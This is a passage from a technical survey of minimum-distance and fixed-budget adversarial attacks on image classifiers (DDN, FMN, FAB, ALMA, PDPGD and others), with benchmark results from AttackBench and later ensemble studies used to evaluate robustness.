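| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Defence A, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Defence B, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
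| Defence C, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Defence D, digits | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The networks trained on the min-max problem lost between one and three points of accuracy, while defences that had looked stronger lost far more. Defence C had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% when APGD used the DLR loss instead. On defence B, random search beat every gradient-based attack. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component, never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack on the same network, whereas cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

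Much of AutoAttack's strength on well-trained networks seems to come from attacking each wrong class separately. In 2023, Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, and it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's results in about a fifth of the time. Targeted APGD did equally well or marginally better with the same 30 steps, so BETA's optimizer does not explain its performance.

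Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Each run tests only one budget, and networks can rank differently at another. AutoAttack can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues ran APGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and recorded when the loss peaked. The number of iterations needed varied widely between images and was often well above AutoAttack's default limit. For some images, even 500 may have been too few.

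## Can the smallest perturbation be found without a fixed penalty weight?

A fixed-budget attack tests one budget per run, and a penalty attack must be rerun with several weights for every image. Since 2015, researchers have built attacks that search for the smallest change in a single run, without a weight chosen in advance. Some adjust a budget after each gradient step, some follow the decision boundary towards the original image, and some keep the penalty but update its weight during the run. These attacks often find adversarial examples closer to the original image than the Carlini-Wagner search does, and use far less computation. Users still have to choose some settings, and none of these attacks guarantees the global minimum.

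### Changing the budget after every step

Bisection over budgets runs a complete attack at each budget. DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2018, changes the budget after every gradient step:

```
δ ← 0;  norm ← 1
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the cross-entropy at x + δ
    v ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
    if the classifier is wrong at x + δ:  norm ← 0.95 · norm
    else:                                 norm ← 1.05 · norm
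    δ ← v, rescaled to length norm
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return the shortest δ that fooled the classifier
```

The gradient step turns the change towards a more damaging direction, and the norm update sets its length.

In the linear example, ignoring the box, every change points in the direction (3, 4), so only its norm matters. The classifier gets the original image right, so the norm grows from 1 to 1.05, which is enough to fool it. The norm then shrinks for 19 steps, to 0.396, where the attack fails. It grows to 0.416, shrinks to 0.395, and keeps alternating. Each pair of steps lowers the norm by 0.25% (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), so the successful changes slowly approach the true minimum of 0.4. When even the larger norm of a pair fails, the norm grows twice in a row and the slow decline starts again. The 51st step gives a successful change of length 0.4007, and the 92nd gives 0.4002.

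In a penalized problem, cross-entropy can outweigh the distance term. DDN can use cross-entropy without this problem because the perturbation's norm depends only on whether the predicted label is wrong and, as in PGD, the length of the gradient doesn't affect the step.

However, when the current image fails at some norm, another image at the same distance may still succeed. On the earlier one-pixel classifier, if DDN's first step darkens the pixel, every later gradient step darkens it further, and the norm settles around 0.3, although brightening by 0.2 would be enough.

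DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity with an attack called FMN. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the budget by estimating how far away the boundary is:

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_q},$$

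where $m$ is the margin and the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. This is the formula for a linear classifier, applied at the current image. In the linear example, the first estimate is 2/5 = 0.4 under L2 and 2/7 under L-infinity, both already correct. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 10, so the estimate doesn't change.

Once FMN has found an image that fools the classifier, it multiplies the budget by $1-\gamma$ whenever the current image fools the classifier and by $1+\gamma$ whenever it doesn't. DDN keeps $\gamma$ at 0.05, so its norm continues to change by 5% at each step. FMN lowers $\gamma$ along a cosine curve, for example from 0.05 to 0.0001, and shrinks its gradient steps in the same way, so the changes become very small.

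FMN also projects the change onto the budget instead of always rescaling it to the budget's full size. According to Pintor and colleagues, constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring nearby changes, especially under sparse distances such as L0 and L1. For L2 and L-infinity, FMN uses the same projections as PGD. The L1 projection shrinks every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits the budget. With a budget of 0.5, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.15, 0.35). The L0 projection keeps only the largest entries, so with a budget of one pixel, the same change becomes (0, 0.8).

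### How FMN compared with Carlini-Wagner

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues attacked four digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. They compared the median distance each attack reached after 1,000 forward passes per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack searched over nine penalty weights, with up to 250 steps for each.

They tuned the attacks in two ways. In one, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. In the other, they used a single setting for all images. The last two columns give the average number of passes each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final distance.

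| Classifier | C-W, best of runs | FMN, best of runs | C-W, one setting | FMN, one setting | C-W, passes | FMN, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, undefended | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 110 | 16 |
| Digits, trained on L-infinity attacks | 4.22 | 1.23 | 5.15 | 1.42 | 799 | 94 |
| Digits, trained on L2 attacks | 2.78 | 2.50 | 3.71 | 2.61 | 335 | 16 |
| Digits, trained with interval bounds | – | 0.94 | – | 1.56 | – | 190 |
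| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 67 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 39 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 33 | 7 |

A dash means Carlini-Wagner fooled the classifier on fewer than half of the images. Time per pass differed by less than 10% between the two attacks, so pass counts are a fair guide to computing time.

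When the attacks were tuned for each image, FMN's advantage on CIFAR-10 was at most 9%. When they used one setting for all images, distances on the two L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks rose by 28% and 35% for Carlini-Wagner, and by 10% and 7% for FMN. This fits the finding that the right penalty weight varies from image to image.

The largest gap, 4.22 against 1.23, is partly due to the limit on passes. A thousand passes allow only about four runs of 250 steps, so Carlini-Wagner could not finish its search over nine weights. In the 2018 tests by Rony and colleagues, the long version of the search reached a mean distance of 2.08 on a digit classifier with the same defence.

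FMN did not beat every other attack that has no penalty weight. On the interval-trained classifier, DDN reached a median perturbation size of 0.79 in the best of its runs and 1.15 with a single setting. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks. They also say that FMN converges to a good local optimum only if its steps become small enough and it runs for long enough.

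### What remains to be tuned

FMN has no penalty weight, but its user still has to choose a loss, an optimizer and step sizes. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) measured how much these choices matter under L-infinity. It made the parts of FMN interchangeable and formed 12 combinations from three losses (cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR), three optimizers and two step-size schedules.

Each combination was given 32 trials per classifier. The first eight covered a wide range of settings. The settings for the other 24 came from a statistical model that predicted the median distance each choice would produce. On separate test images, the top-ranked combination reduced the accuracy of all 12 defended classifiers by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the default FMN did at the standard budgets.

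The best combination used DLR on all nine CIFAR-10 networks but the plain margin on two of the three ImageNet networks. For plain gradient descent with DLR and a cosine schedule, the best initial step size on CIFAR-10 also varied, from 0.03, the smallest value allowed, to 0.30.

Mura and colleagues have to repeat the tuning for each new classifier. On a batch of 128 images, one 200-step attack took 7.5 seconds, and 32 tuning trials of one combination took 263 seconds. Their method still needs a search, but one search serves all the images attacked on a classifier, while Carlini-Wagner searches again for each image.

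### Counting pixels with a weight that needs no search

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, which makes it awkward for most of these attacks. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed inputs with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimizes

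$$\max(m, 0) + \mathbb{1}[\text{still correct}] + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and the middle term is 1 until the attack succeeds.

This is still a weighted sum, but nobody has to search for the weight. An image that the classifier gets right scores at least 1, while an image that fools it scores less than 1 because the last term is always below 1. So if any image in the box fools the classifier, the global minimizer does too. The middle term is the exact yes-or-no penalty, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so the hinge supplies one.

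The approximation can favour the wrong solution, because it counts ten changes of 0.01 as 0.91 in total, less than a single change of 0.5. After each step, σ-zero therefore resets to zero every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises slightly while the attack is succeeding, to make the perturbation sparser, and falls while it is failing. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings on all 18 of their classifiers. They report higher success rates, smaller perturbations and better efficiency than competing sparse attacks. As with DDN and FMN, gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum.

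### Following the decision boundary

A different approach works directly with the geometry of the boundary. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the network as linear around the current image and jumps to the boundary of that linear approximation. With two classes, the step is

$$r = -\frac{m(x_i)}{\|\nabla m(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x_i).$$

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the logit gap and its gradient for each wrong class, then steps towards the class whose linearized boundary is nearest. It repeats this until the label changes, then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary. In the linear example, DeepFool takes one step, to (0.24, 0.32), and the extra 2% brings the distance to 0.408.

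On a curved boundary, DeepFool can stop at a point that isn't the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the margin is $1 - a - 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are unbounded changes to two inputs. At the original image, only $a$ affects the margin to first order, so DeepFool moves to (1, 0), a distance of 1, and stops. The nearest adversarial change is about (0.57, 0.37), at a distance of 0.68. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and may not reach the optimum.

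FAB, the boundary attack by Croce and Hein, adds a pull towards the original image $x$. At each iteration, it projects both the current image $x_i$ and the original onto the linearized boundary, respecting the box. If $\delta_i$ and $\delta_0$ are the moves that these two projections require, the next image is

$$(1-\alpha)(x_i + \eta\,\delta_i) + \alpha(x + \eta\,\delta_0), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\|\delta_i\| + \|\delta_0\|},\; \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

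clipped to the box. The factor $\eta$, typically 1.05, makes the step slightly too long so that it crosses the boundary. Near the boundary, $\alpha$ is small and the attack relies mostly on the local projection, since the linear approximation may be poor as far away as the original image. After each success, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and starts again from there.

In the curved example, FAB's first iteration lands at (1.05, 0), slightly farther out than DeepFool's. FAB then moves back to (0.945, 0), where the gradient shows that raising $b$ also helps. With $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$, the next three successful images are at distances of 0.92, 0.82 and 0.76. At the end of a run, FAB uses three more forward passes to look for a closer crossing point on the line between its best image and the original.

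Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass has to produce a gradient for every class. That is slow on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also made a version that considers only one wrong class per run. The projections take little time compared with a pass through a deep network.

FAB has no penalty weight and no fixed step size. Rescaling the logits doesn't change its result, so it avoids the scaling problem that can stop PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein compared L2 attacks on six classifiers, trained on digits or CIFAR-10, at five perturbation budgets each. Average accuracy over these 30 cases was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. For 1,000 images of digits, Carlini-Wagner took 944 seconds and FAB took 161.

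FAB still requires choosing $\alpha_{\max}$, $\eta$ and the number of restarts. Croce and Hein used different values of $\alpha_{\max}$ and $\eta$ for photographs than for smaller images. In Pintor and colleagues' tests on the interval-trained digit classifier, FAB's median L2 distance was 2.97 when they took the best run for each image and 16.30 when they used one setting for all images.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, approach the boundary from the other side. Their attack, usually called Brendel-Bethge, starts from an image that the classifier already puts in a wrong class, such as a photograph of something else. Up to ten steps of bisection on the line to the original image find a point near the boundary. From each point $\tilde x$, the attack then chooses the step $s$ that solves

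$$\text{minimize } \|x - \tilde x - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla m(\tilde x)\cdot s = -m(\tilde x), \quad \|s\|_2^2 \le r, \quad \tilde x + s \in [0,1]^d.$$

The equality keeps the new point on the linearized boundary. The published formula lacks the minus sign. The limit $r$ defines a trust region, where the attack relies on the linear approximation.

Suppose the attack on the linear example starts from the change (0, 1). Bisection shrinks it to (0, 0.5), which is on the boundary at a distance of 0.5. If each step can be at most 0.1 long, three steps along the line $3a + 4b = 2$ reduce the distance to 0.447, 0.412 and then 0.4.

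This approach avoids flat regions around the original image, which can stall attacks that start there. In the earlier example of a flat margin, bisection from a distant adversarial image goes directly to the boundary.

Each step requires computing a gradient and solving a small optimization problem. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable, so Brendel and colleagues wrote special ones for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. They report that these solvers have little effect on running time, but Pintor and colleagues measured a larger effect in some cases. In untargeted L2 attacks on the undefended digit classifier, Brendel-Bethge and FMN both took about 4.4 milliseconds per pass. In targeted attacks, Brendel-Bethge took 26 milliseconds and FMN took 4.5.

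The Brendel-Bethge attack's main setting is its trust region, and its results are not very sensitive to that choice. In the 2019 tests, making the trust region 100 times too large or too small changed the results by less than 15%, whereas a learning rate wrong by a factor of 10 made Carlini-Wagner almost 50% worse. After extensive tuning of both attacks, Brendel-Bethge reached a median L2 distance of 1.15 on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, and Carlini-Wagner reached 3.24. On a distilled digit classifier, the medians were much closer, at 1.07 and 1.09.

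Later users had less success with the Brendel-Bethge attack. In 2020, Rony and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its official implementations kept crashing, and when it ran, its median distances were larger than FAB's. Under L0, Pintor and colleagues found that the attack changed a median of 8 input values on the L-infinity-trained digit classifier when they kept the best run for each image, but 152 when they used one setting for all images.

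An attack that follows the boundary finds the nearest point only if it is on the part of the boundary that contains that point. The one-pixel classifier has two separate boundary points, 0.2 and −0.3. Brendel-Bethge stays at −0.3 if it starts from a darker image, and DeepFool does the same if its first step darkens the pixel. FAB can escape by restarting at half the distance of its best result. Here the restart changes the pixel by 0.15 in either direction, and a restart on the brighter side leads to 0.2.

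### Updating the weight during the attack

The remaining attacks keep the distance and the penalty in one objective but treat the weight as something to learn. Rony and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with ALMA, which adapts the augmented Lagrangian method from general optimization. It minimizes

$$D(x, x') + P(h, \rho, \mu),$$

where $h$ is the margin rescaled by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The multiplier $\mu$ is the slope of the penalty at the boundary, and the penalty parameter $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty curves. ALMA uses

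$$P = \begin{cases} \mu h + \mu\rho h^2 + \tfrac16 \rho^2 h^3 & \text{if } h \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & \text{if } h < 0. \end{cases}$$

Each update replaces the multiplier $\mu$ with the slope of $P$ at the current $h$. If $\mu = \rho = 1$ and the attack is failing with $h = 0.5$, the slope is 2.125, so the weight on misclassification rises. If the attack has overshot to $h = -0.5$, the slope is 0.44, so the weight falls. The slope equals $\mu$ only when $h = 0$, so the updates can settle only at the boundary. In the linear example with squared distance and the plain margin, they can settle only at $\mu = 0.16$, the correct weight.

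The curvature of $P$ can also help where no fixed weight works. In the earlier problem of minimizing $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, the correct weight turned the constrained solution into a maximum of the weighted sum. If $P$ replaces the linear penalty, the second derivative at that solution is

$$\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,\rho - \frac{2}{\sqrt3},$$

which is positive once $\rho$ exceeds 4/3. The solution is then a local minimum, and gradient descent can reach it.

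A textbook augmented Lagrangian method approximately solves a whole minimization problem before each update of $\mu$. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks that normally take a few hundred steps in total. The method also needs a rule for deciding when each problem is solved well enough, so the number of steps can't be fixed in advance. ALMA instead updates $\mu$ at every gradient step.

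Updating so often made $\mu$ spike, and the penalty then pushed the image far from the original. ALMA therefore smooths the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,P'(h).$$

On one digit image, the final L2 distance was 1.71 with smoothing and 2.13 without it. Every ten steps, ALMA also multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if it has not yet found an adversarial example and $h$ has fallen by less than 5%. A larger $\rho$ makes success more likely but tends to increase the final distance.

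The user still has to choose the smoothing factor and the size of the first step. The smoothing factor depends on the length of the run (0.9 for 1,000 steps, 0.5 for 100). The first step depends on the distance measure, and about a tenth of the expected final distance works well, so the user needs a rough estimate of that distance beforehand. Rony and colleagues kept both settings the same across all datasets and classifiers. With 1,000 steps, ALMA matched or beat the Carlini-Wagner search's median L2 distances on CIFAR-10 and photographs, using about an eighth as many passes as even the shorter version of that search.

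ALMA needs no projection, so it works with distances that DDN, FMN and the boundary attacks can't easily handle. One is CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look to people. On photographs, ALMA reached a median CIEDE2000 distance of 0.63, compared with 1.39 for a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to it. ALMA does worse under L1, where its median on photographs was 12.1 and FMN's was 7.6, although FMN failed on 6% of the images. ALMA also omits the inner minimizations on which the textbook method's convergence theory depends, and even that theory doesn't generally guarantee a global minimum on a non-convex problem.

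PDPGD, the attack by Matyasko and Chau, treats the search for a weight as a game between two players. One player chooses the change $r$ to minimize

$$\lambda_1\|r\| + \lambda_2 \log\big(1 + e^{m(x+r)}\big),$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive and add up to 1. The other player chooses the weights, and its payoff depends on whether the classifier still gives the right label. The player that moves the image needs gradients, so it uses the smooth surrogate. The player that sets the weights doesn't need them, so it can use the true test. When the attack fails, $\lambda_2$ rises, and when it succeeds, $\lambda_2$ can fall. Both players move at every step, so the attack doesn't have to start again for each weight.

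For distances that aren't smooth, PDPGD takes a gradient step on the surrogate alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the point that best balances a small distance against staying close to where the gradient step ended. With a strength of 0.02, the L1 operator shrinks every entry by 0.02, turning (0.24, 0.05) into (0.22, 0.03). The L0 operator sets every entry below $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.2$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0.24, 0).

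Matyasko and Chau fixed the starting value and learning rate of the weights at 0.1, but they chose the learning rate for the image separately for each classifier, from 1, 0.1 and 0.01. They also smoothed the weights, as ALMA does.

The two players optimize different functions, so the game isn't zero-sum, and its theory provides only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which describes the whole sequence of moves instead of one final pair. Gradient descent is guaranteed to reach even this equilibrium only if the first player's objective is convex, which it generally isn't for a neural network. PDPGD returns the closest successful image it found at any step, whether or not the game has reached an equilibrium.

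## Which formulation serves which purpose today?

The best formulation depends on the distance and the purpose. The most accurate attacks for measuring the smallest change under a standard distance no longer restart for each penalty weight, although several still use a penalty. A fixed budget suits cases where the attacker's limit is stated, and it reduces the computation needed for training. A penalty is still the natural choice when the distance has no projection formula or when the altered input must meet constraints beyond the pixel range.

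### Measuring the smallest distance

AttackBench, a peer-reviewed 2025 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 20 attacks in 102 implementations. The implementations come from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors, and are tested on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four classifiers for photographs. A wrapper around each classifier counts queries and records the closest adversarial example from any step, so an implementation isn't penalized for returning its last image instead of its best. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, which halts the attack's progress without changing its code.

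The benchmark also includes fixed-budget attacks. It searches over the budget for these, doubling it after a failure and halving it after a success until it has one of each, then bisecting. The ten runs of this search share the 2,000 queries.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compute the area $A$ under the robustness curve that its results give. They also compute the area $A^*$ under the curve built from the best result for each image across all attacks. Both areas run up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. With $\rho(0)$ as the accuracy on unaltered images, the score is

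$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the smallest distances any attack has found are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The area under the best curve is their average, 0.25. If an attack matches these distances but returns 0.4 on the third image, its area is 0.275 and its score is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 83 on a scale of 100. If the hardest image had needed a change of 4 instead of 0.4, the same error on the third image would have given a score of 99. One very robust image can therefore push every score towards 100, and a one-point gap may reflect a sizeable error on typical images.

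Averaging the scores over the classifiers gives the ranking. These were the leaders:

| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | How it treats the distance | Best on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | penalty with a constant weight | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | penalty with weights updated at every step | APGD for L1 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9 | norm adjusted after every step | DDN |
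| L-infinity | targeted APGD | 97.6 | fixed budget, with a search over budgets | targeted APGD |

No formulation wins everywhere. APGD with a search over budgets also scored 92.9 under L2 on CIFAR-10, level with DDN.

Carlini-Wagner appears in none of the top-five rankings. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, its best implementation averages 81.8, while fifth-placed FMN scores 90.8. Under L-infinity, it is among the five worst attacks, with a score of 62.5. One L-infinity version fooled an adversarially trained network on every image but scored only 0.6, because its changes to the images were far larger than necessary.

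Cinà and colleagues had to shorten Carlini-Wagner's default search to fit the query limit, so the ranking measures only what the attack achieves with limited computation.

An attack's implementation can affect its score more than its formulation does. On photographs under L2, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9 and the original code scored 36.2. The library's use of the DLR loss instead of the original's cross-entropy probably explains much of the difference. Another library ran APGD with five random starts per budget instead of one and ran out of queries before it reached the smaller budgets. Its L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 26, compared with 91 for the original.

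### Combining attacks under a query limit

Different attacks work best on different images, so evaluators often run several. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of queries among them. They attacked 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for photographs, under all four distances. Their pool omits Carlini-Wagner but has seven other minimum-distortion solvers: σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD, PDGD (PDPGD without the proximal step) and a new one, APGD-min.

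APGD-min adapts APGD to search for the smallest adversarial change in a single run. It keeps APGD's projected steps but sets and adjusts the budget for each image much as FMN does, and scales the step size with the budget. When APGD-min halves its step size at a checkpoint, it resumes from the closest adversarial example, whereas APGD resumes from the image with the highest loss.

Each solver can run without a target, towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, or, in most cases, from five random starting points. A run can use up to 1,000 queries. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds or extends the run that raises the average score most per extra query. For example, it chooses a gain of 0.4 points for 100 queries over a gain of 1 point for 500. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 of the models and tested them on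 the other 13.

The largest L2 ensemble allocates 9,100 of its 12,000 queries to ALMA and PDGD, which both keep a penalty and update its weight during the run. The rest go to APGD-min. DDN led the L2 ranking in AttackBench but gets no queries, because the procedure scores an attack only by how much it improves on what the others have already found. Under L1 and L-infinity, APGD-min gets most of the queries (9,000 and 7,500, respectively).

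For comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines to form a curve. The table gives results on the 13 test models for the 12,000-query ensembles. A negative difference in the last column means the ensemble found more errors than AutoAttack.

| Distance | Mean score, ensemble | Mean score, AutoAttack | Ensemble at least as good, whole curve | Ensemble at least as good, standard budget | Difference in accuracy at standard budget |
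|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 99.6 | 99.2 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The whole-curve scores may favour the ensembles. They measure closeness to the best results from the pool that Scionis and colleagues used to build the ensembles. AutoAttack's curve is also approximated by straight lines between ten points, which overstates the area under it wherever the true curve bends upwards. At the standard budgets, where neither problem arises, the ensembles clearly win under L2, but AutoAttack keeps a slight lead under L-infinity, the distance that most defences target.

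AutoAttack can also take much less computation for a single budget, because it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds. On the test models, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles are unreliable for networks with masked gradients, because every solver in the pool needs gradients. AutoAttack includes a random-search attack for such networks.

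### One budget or the whole curve?

Ranking networks by their accuracy at a single budget can be misleading. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity changes keeps 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together keeps 58.9%. But the second network is more accurate at larger budgets.

Such reversals can change whole rankings. Under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity, all ten models for photographs moved by at least two. But these counts overstate the practical problem, because models can change places over a fraction of a point, and rankings at very small budgets mostly reflect accuracy on unaltered images. Scionis and colleagues report only one L-infinity pair whose order reverses beyond the standard budget, so their evidence against using a single budget is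 stronger for L2.

Their alternative, the Defense Optimality Index, compares each model with an ideal one. Each model has a smallest adversarial distance found for each image, and the ideal model is given the largest of these. A model's index is the area under its robustness curve as a share of the area under the ideal model's curve. By this measure, the two networks above score almost the same, 59.5 and 60.4, although they differ by 12 points at the standard budget.

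The area under the curve weights every budget equally, including budgets too large to matter for a particular use. It also doesn't distinguish a model that is robust to small changes from one that only holds up better against large ones, so Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the curve as well. The evaluator also still has to choose the distance. For example, one network trained against L0 changes ranks first on CIFAR-10 under L0, with an index of 72.2, but scores 13.5 under L-infinity, where AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero at the standard budget.

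If the application sets a limit, a fixed budget is the more direct test. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. A defender then needs to know how many images the model still classifies correctly under changes of that size, which an average over other sizes doesn't show. Fixed budgets also make results easy to compare. RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at set L2 and L-infinity budgets, so different groups can run the same test.

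An L1 budget limits the total change but not how much of it falls on one pixel, so it can leave part of the threat unspecified. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a cap on the change to each pixel value and projects exactly onto the set of changes that satisfy the L1 budget, the cap and the pixel range together. With an L1 budget of 0.5 and no cap, the change (0.6, 0.8) projects to (0.15, 0.35). With a cap of 0.3, it projects to (0.2, 0.3), which still uses the full budget. Clipping the first result to the cap instead gives (0.15, 0.3), which leaves 0.05 of the budget unused.

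The tests covered 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. Caps of at most 32 brightness levels preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. Enforcing the cap during the attack preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping at the end. In one case, a cap of 4 levels raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%. A cap only removes options, so the uncapped attack must have missed errors within its budget.

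### Training on the closest examples

Adversarial training usually relies on PGD, because the full Carlini-Wagner search is too slow. But DDN also runs in a fixed number of steps, and in 2018 Rony and colleagues used it to train networks on examples close to the boundary. They compared these networks with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues:

| Images | L2 budget of the test | Accuracy, DDN training | Accuracy, Mądry and colleagues |
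|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 87.2% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 67.6% | 56.1% |

So the smallest-change problem can be useful for training once it no longer requires a search over weights, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than a fixed budget. The published defence by Mądry and colleagues was designed for L-infinity changes and the test used L2, which may explain part of the gap. Accuracy has also risen since then. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues kept 77.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same L2 budget of 0.5.

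The two kinds of training example also differ in their loss. An image exactly on the boundary between two classes has a cross-entropy of about 0.69 if the other classes have negligible probability, regardless of how far the boundary is from the original image. An image at the edge of a fixed budget has a high loss if the boundary is close to the original and a low one if it is distant. Fixed-budget training therefore gives more weight to the images on which the network is least robust.

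### Distances without an easy projection

Penalty attacks need no projection, which is an advantage when distance is measured with LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a neural network's features. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no simple shape, and projecting onto it would require solving another optimization problem through that network.

In the 2020 tests by Rony and colleagues, a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to LPIPS beat ALMA on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on photographs. The table adds the cost of each attack and a third method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, designed by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, which Rony and colleagues ran with a bisection over budgets. Distances are medians in hundredths:

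| Attack | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-10, forward passes | Photographs, distance | Photographs, forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner type, nine weights | 0.47 | 6,658 | 2.07 | 4,950 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.60 | 1,000 | 1.13 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 2.47 | 100 | 1.59 | 100 |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 5.39 | 1,118 | 5.79 | 1,211 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence for the old search over weights. There, the search found examples 22% closer than ALMA's, but used more than six times as many forward passes. On photographs, it did worse than even the 100-step version of ALMA. Rony and colleagues describe the adapted attack as on par with ALMA or better on both datasets, but their figures for photographs contradict this. A penalty with an adaptive weight handles the same distances, so generality alone is no longer a reason to search over fixed weights.

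The Lagrangian perceptual attack, by contrast, maximizes the classifier's loss and penalizes the image only for exceeding a perceptual budget. It raises the penalty's weight when a run ends outside that budget. It therefore solves the fixed-budget problem with a penalty instead of a projection. Its large distances in the table come from a task it wasn't designed for.

General methods can also avoid mistakes in specialized code. Rony and colleagues tested PerC-AL, an attack made specifically for the colour distance CIEDE2000. On CIFAR-10 its median distance was 2.72, compared with 0.93 for the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.78 for ALMA. They found errors in PerC-AL's implementation of CIEDE2000 that produced wrong values and gradients.

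The elastic-net attack extends Carlini-Wagner to sparser changes by minimizing

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The user fixes $\beta$, which balances the two distances, and the attack searches over $c$ as Carlini-Wagner does. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it reached a median L1 distance of 5.44 with 4,284 forward passes, while FMN reached 3.54 with 1,000. The attack still placed fifth for L1 on both datasets in AttackBench. But L1 has an exact projection, so a penalty is no longer the only practical option for this distance.

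### Feature rules and measurement errors

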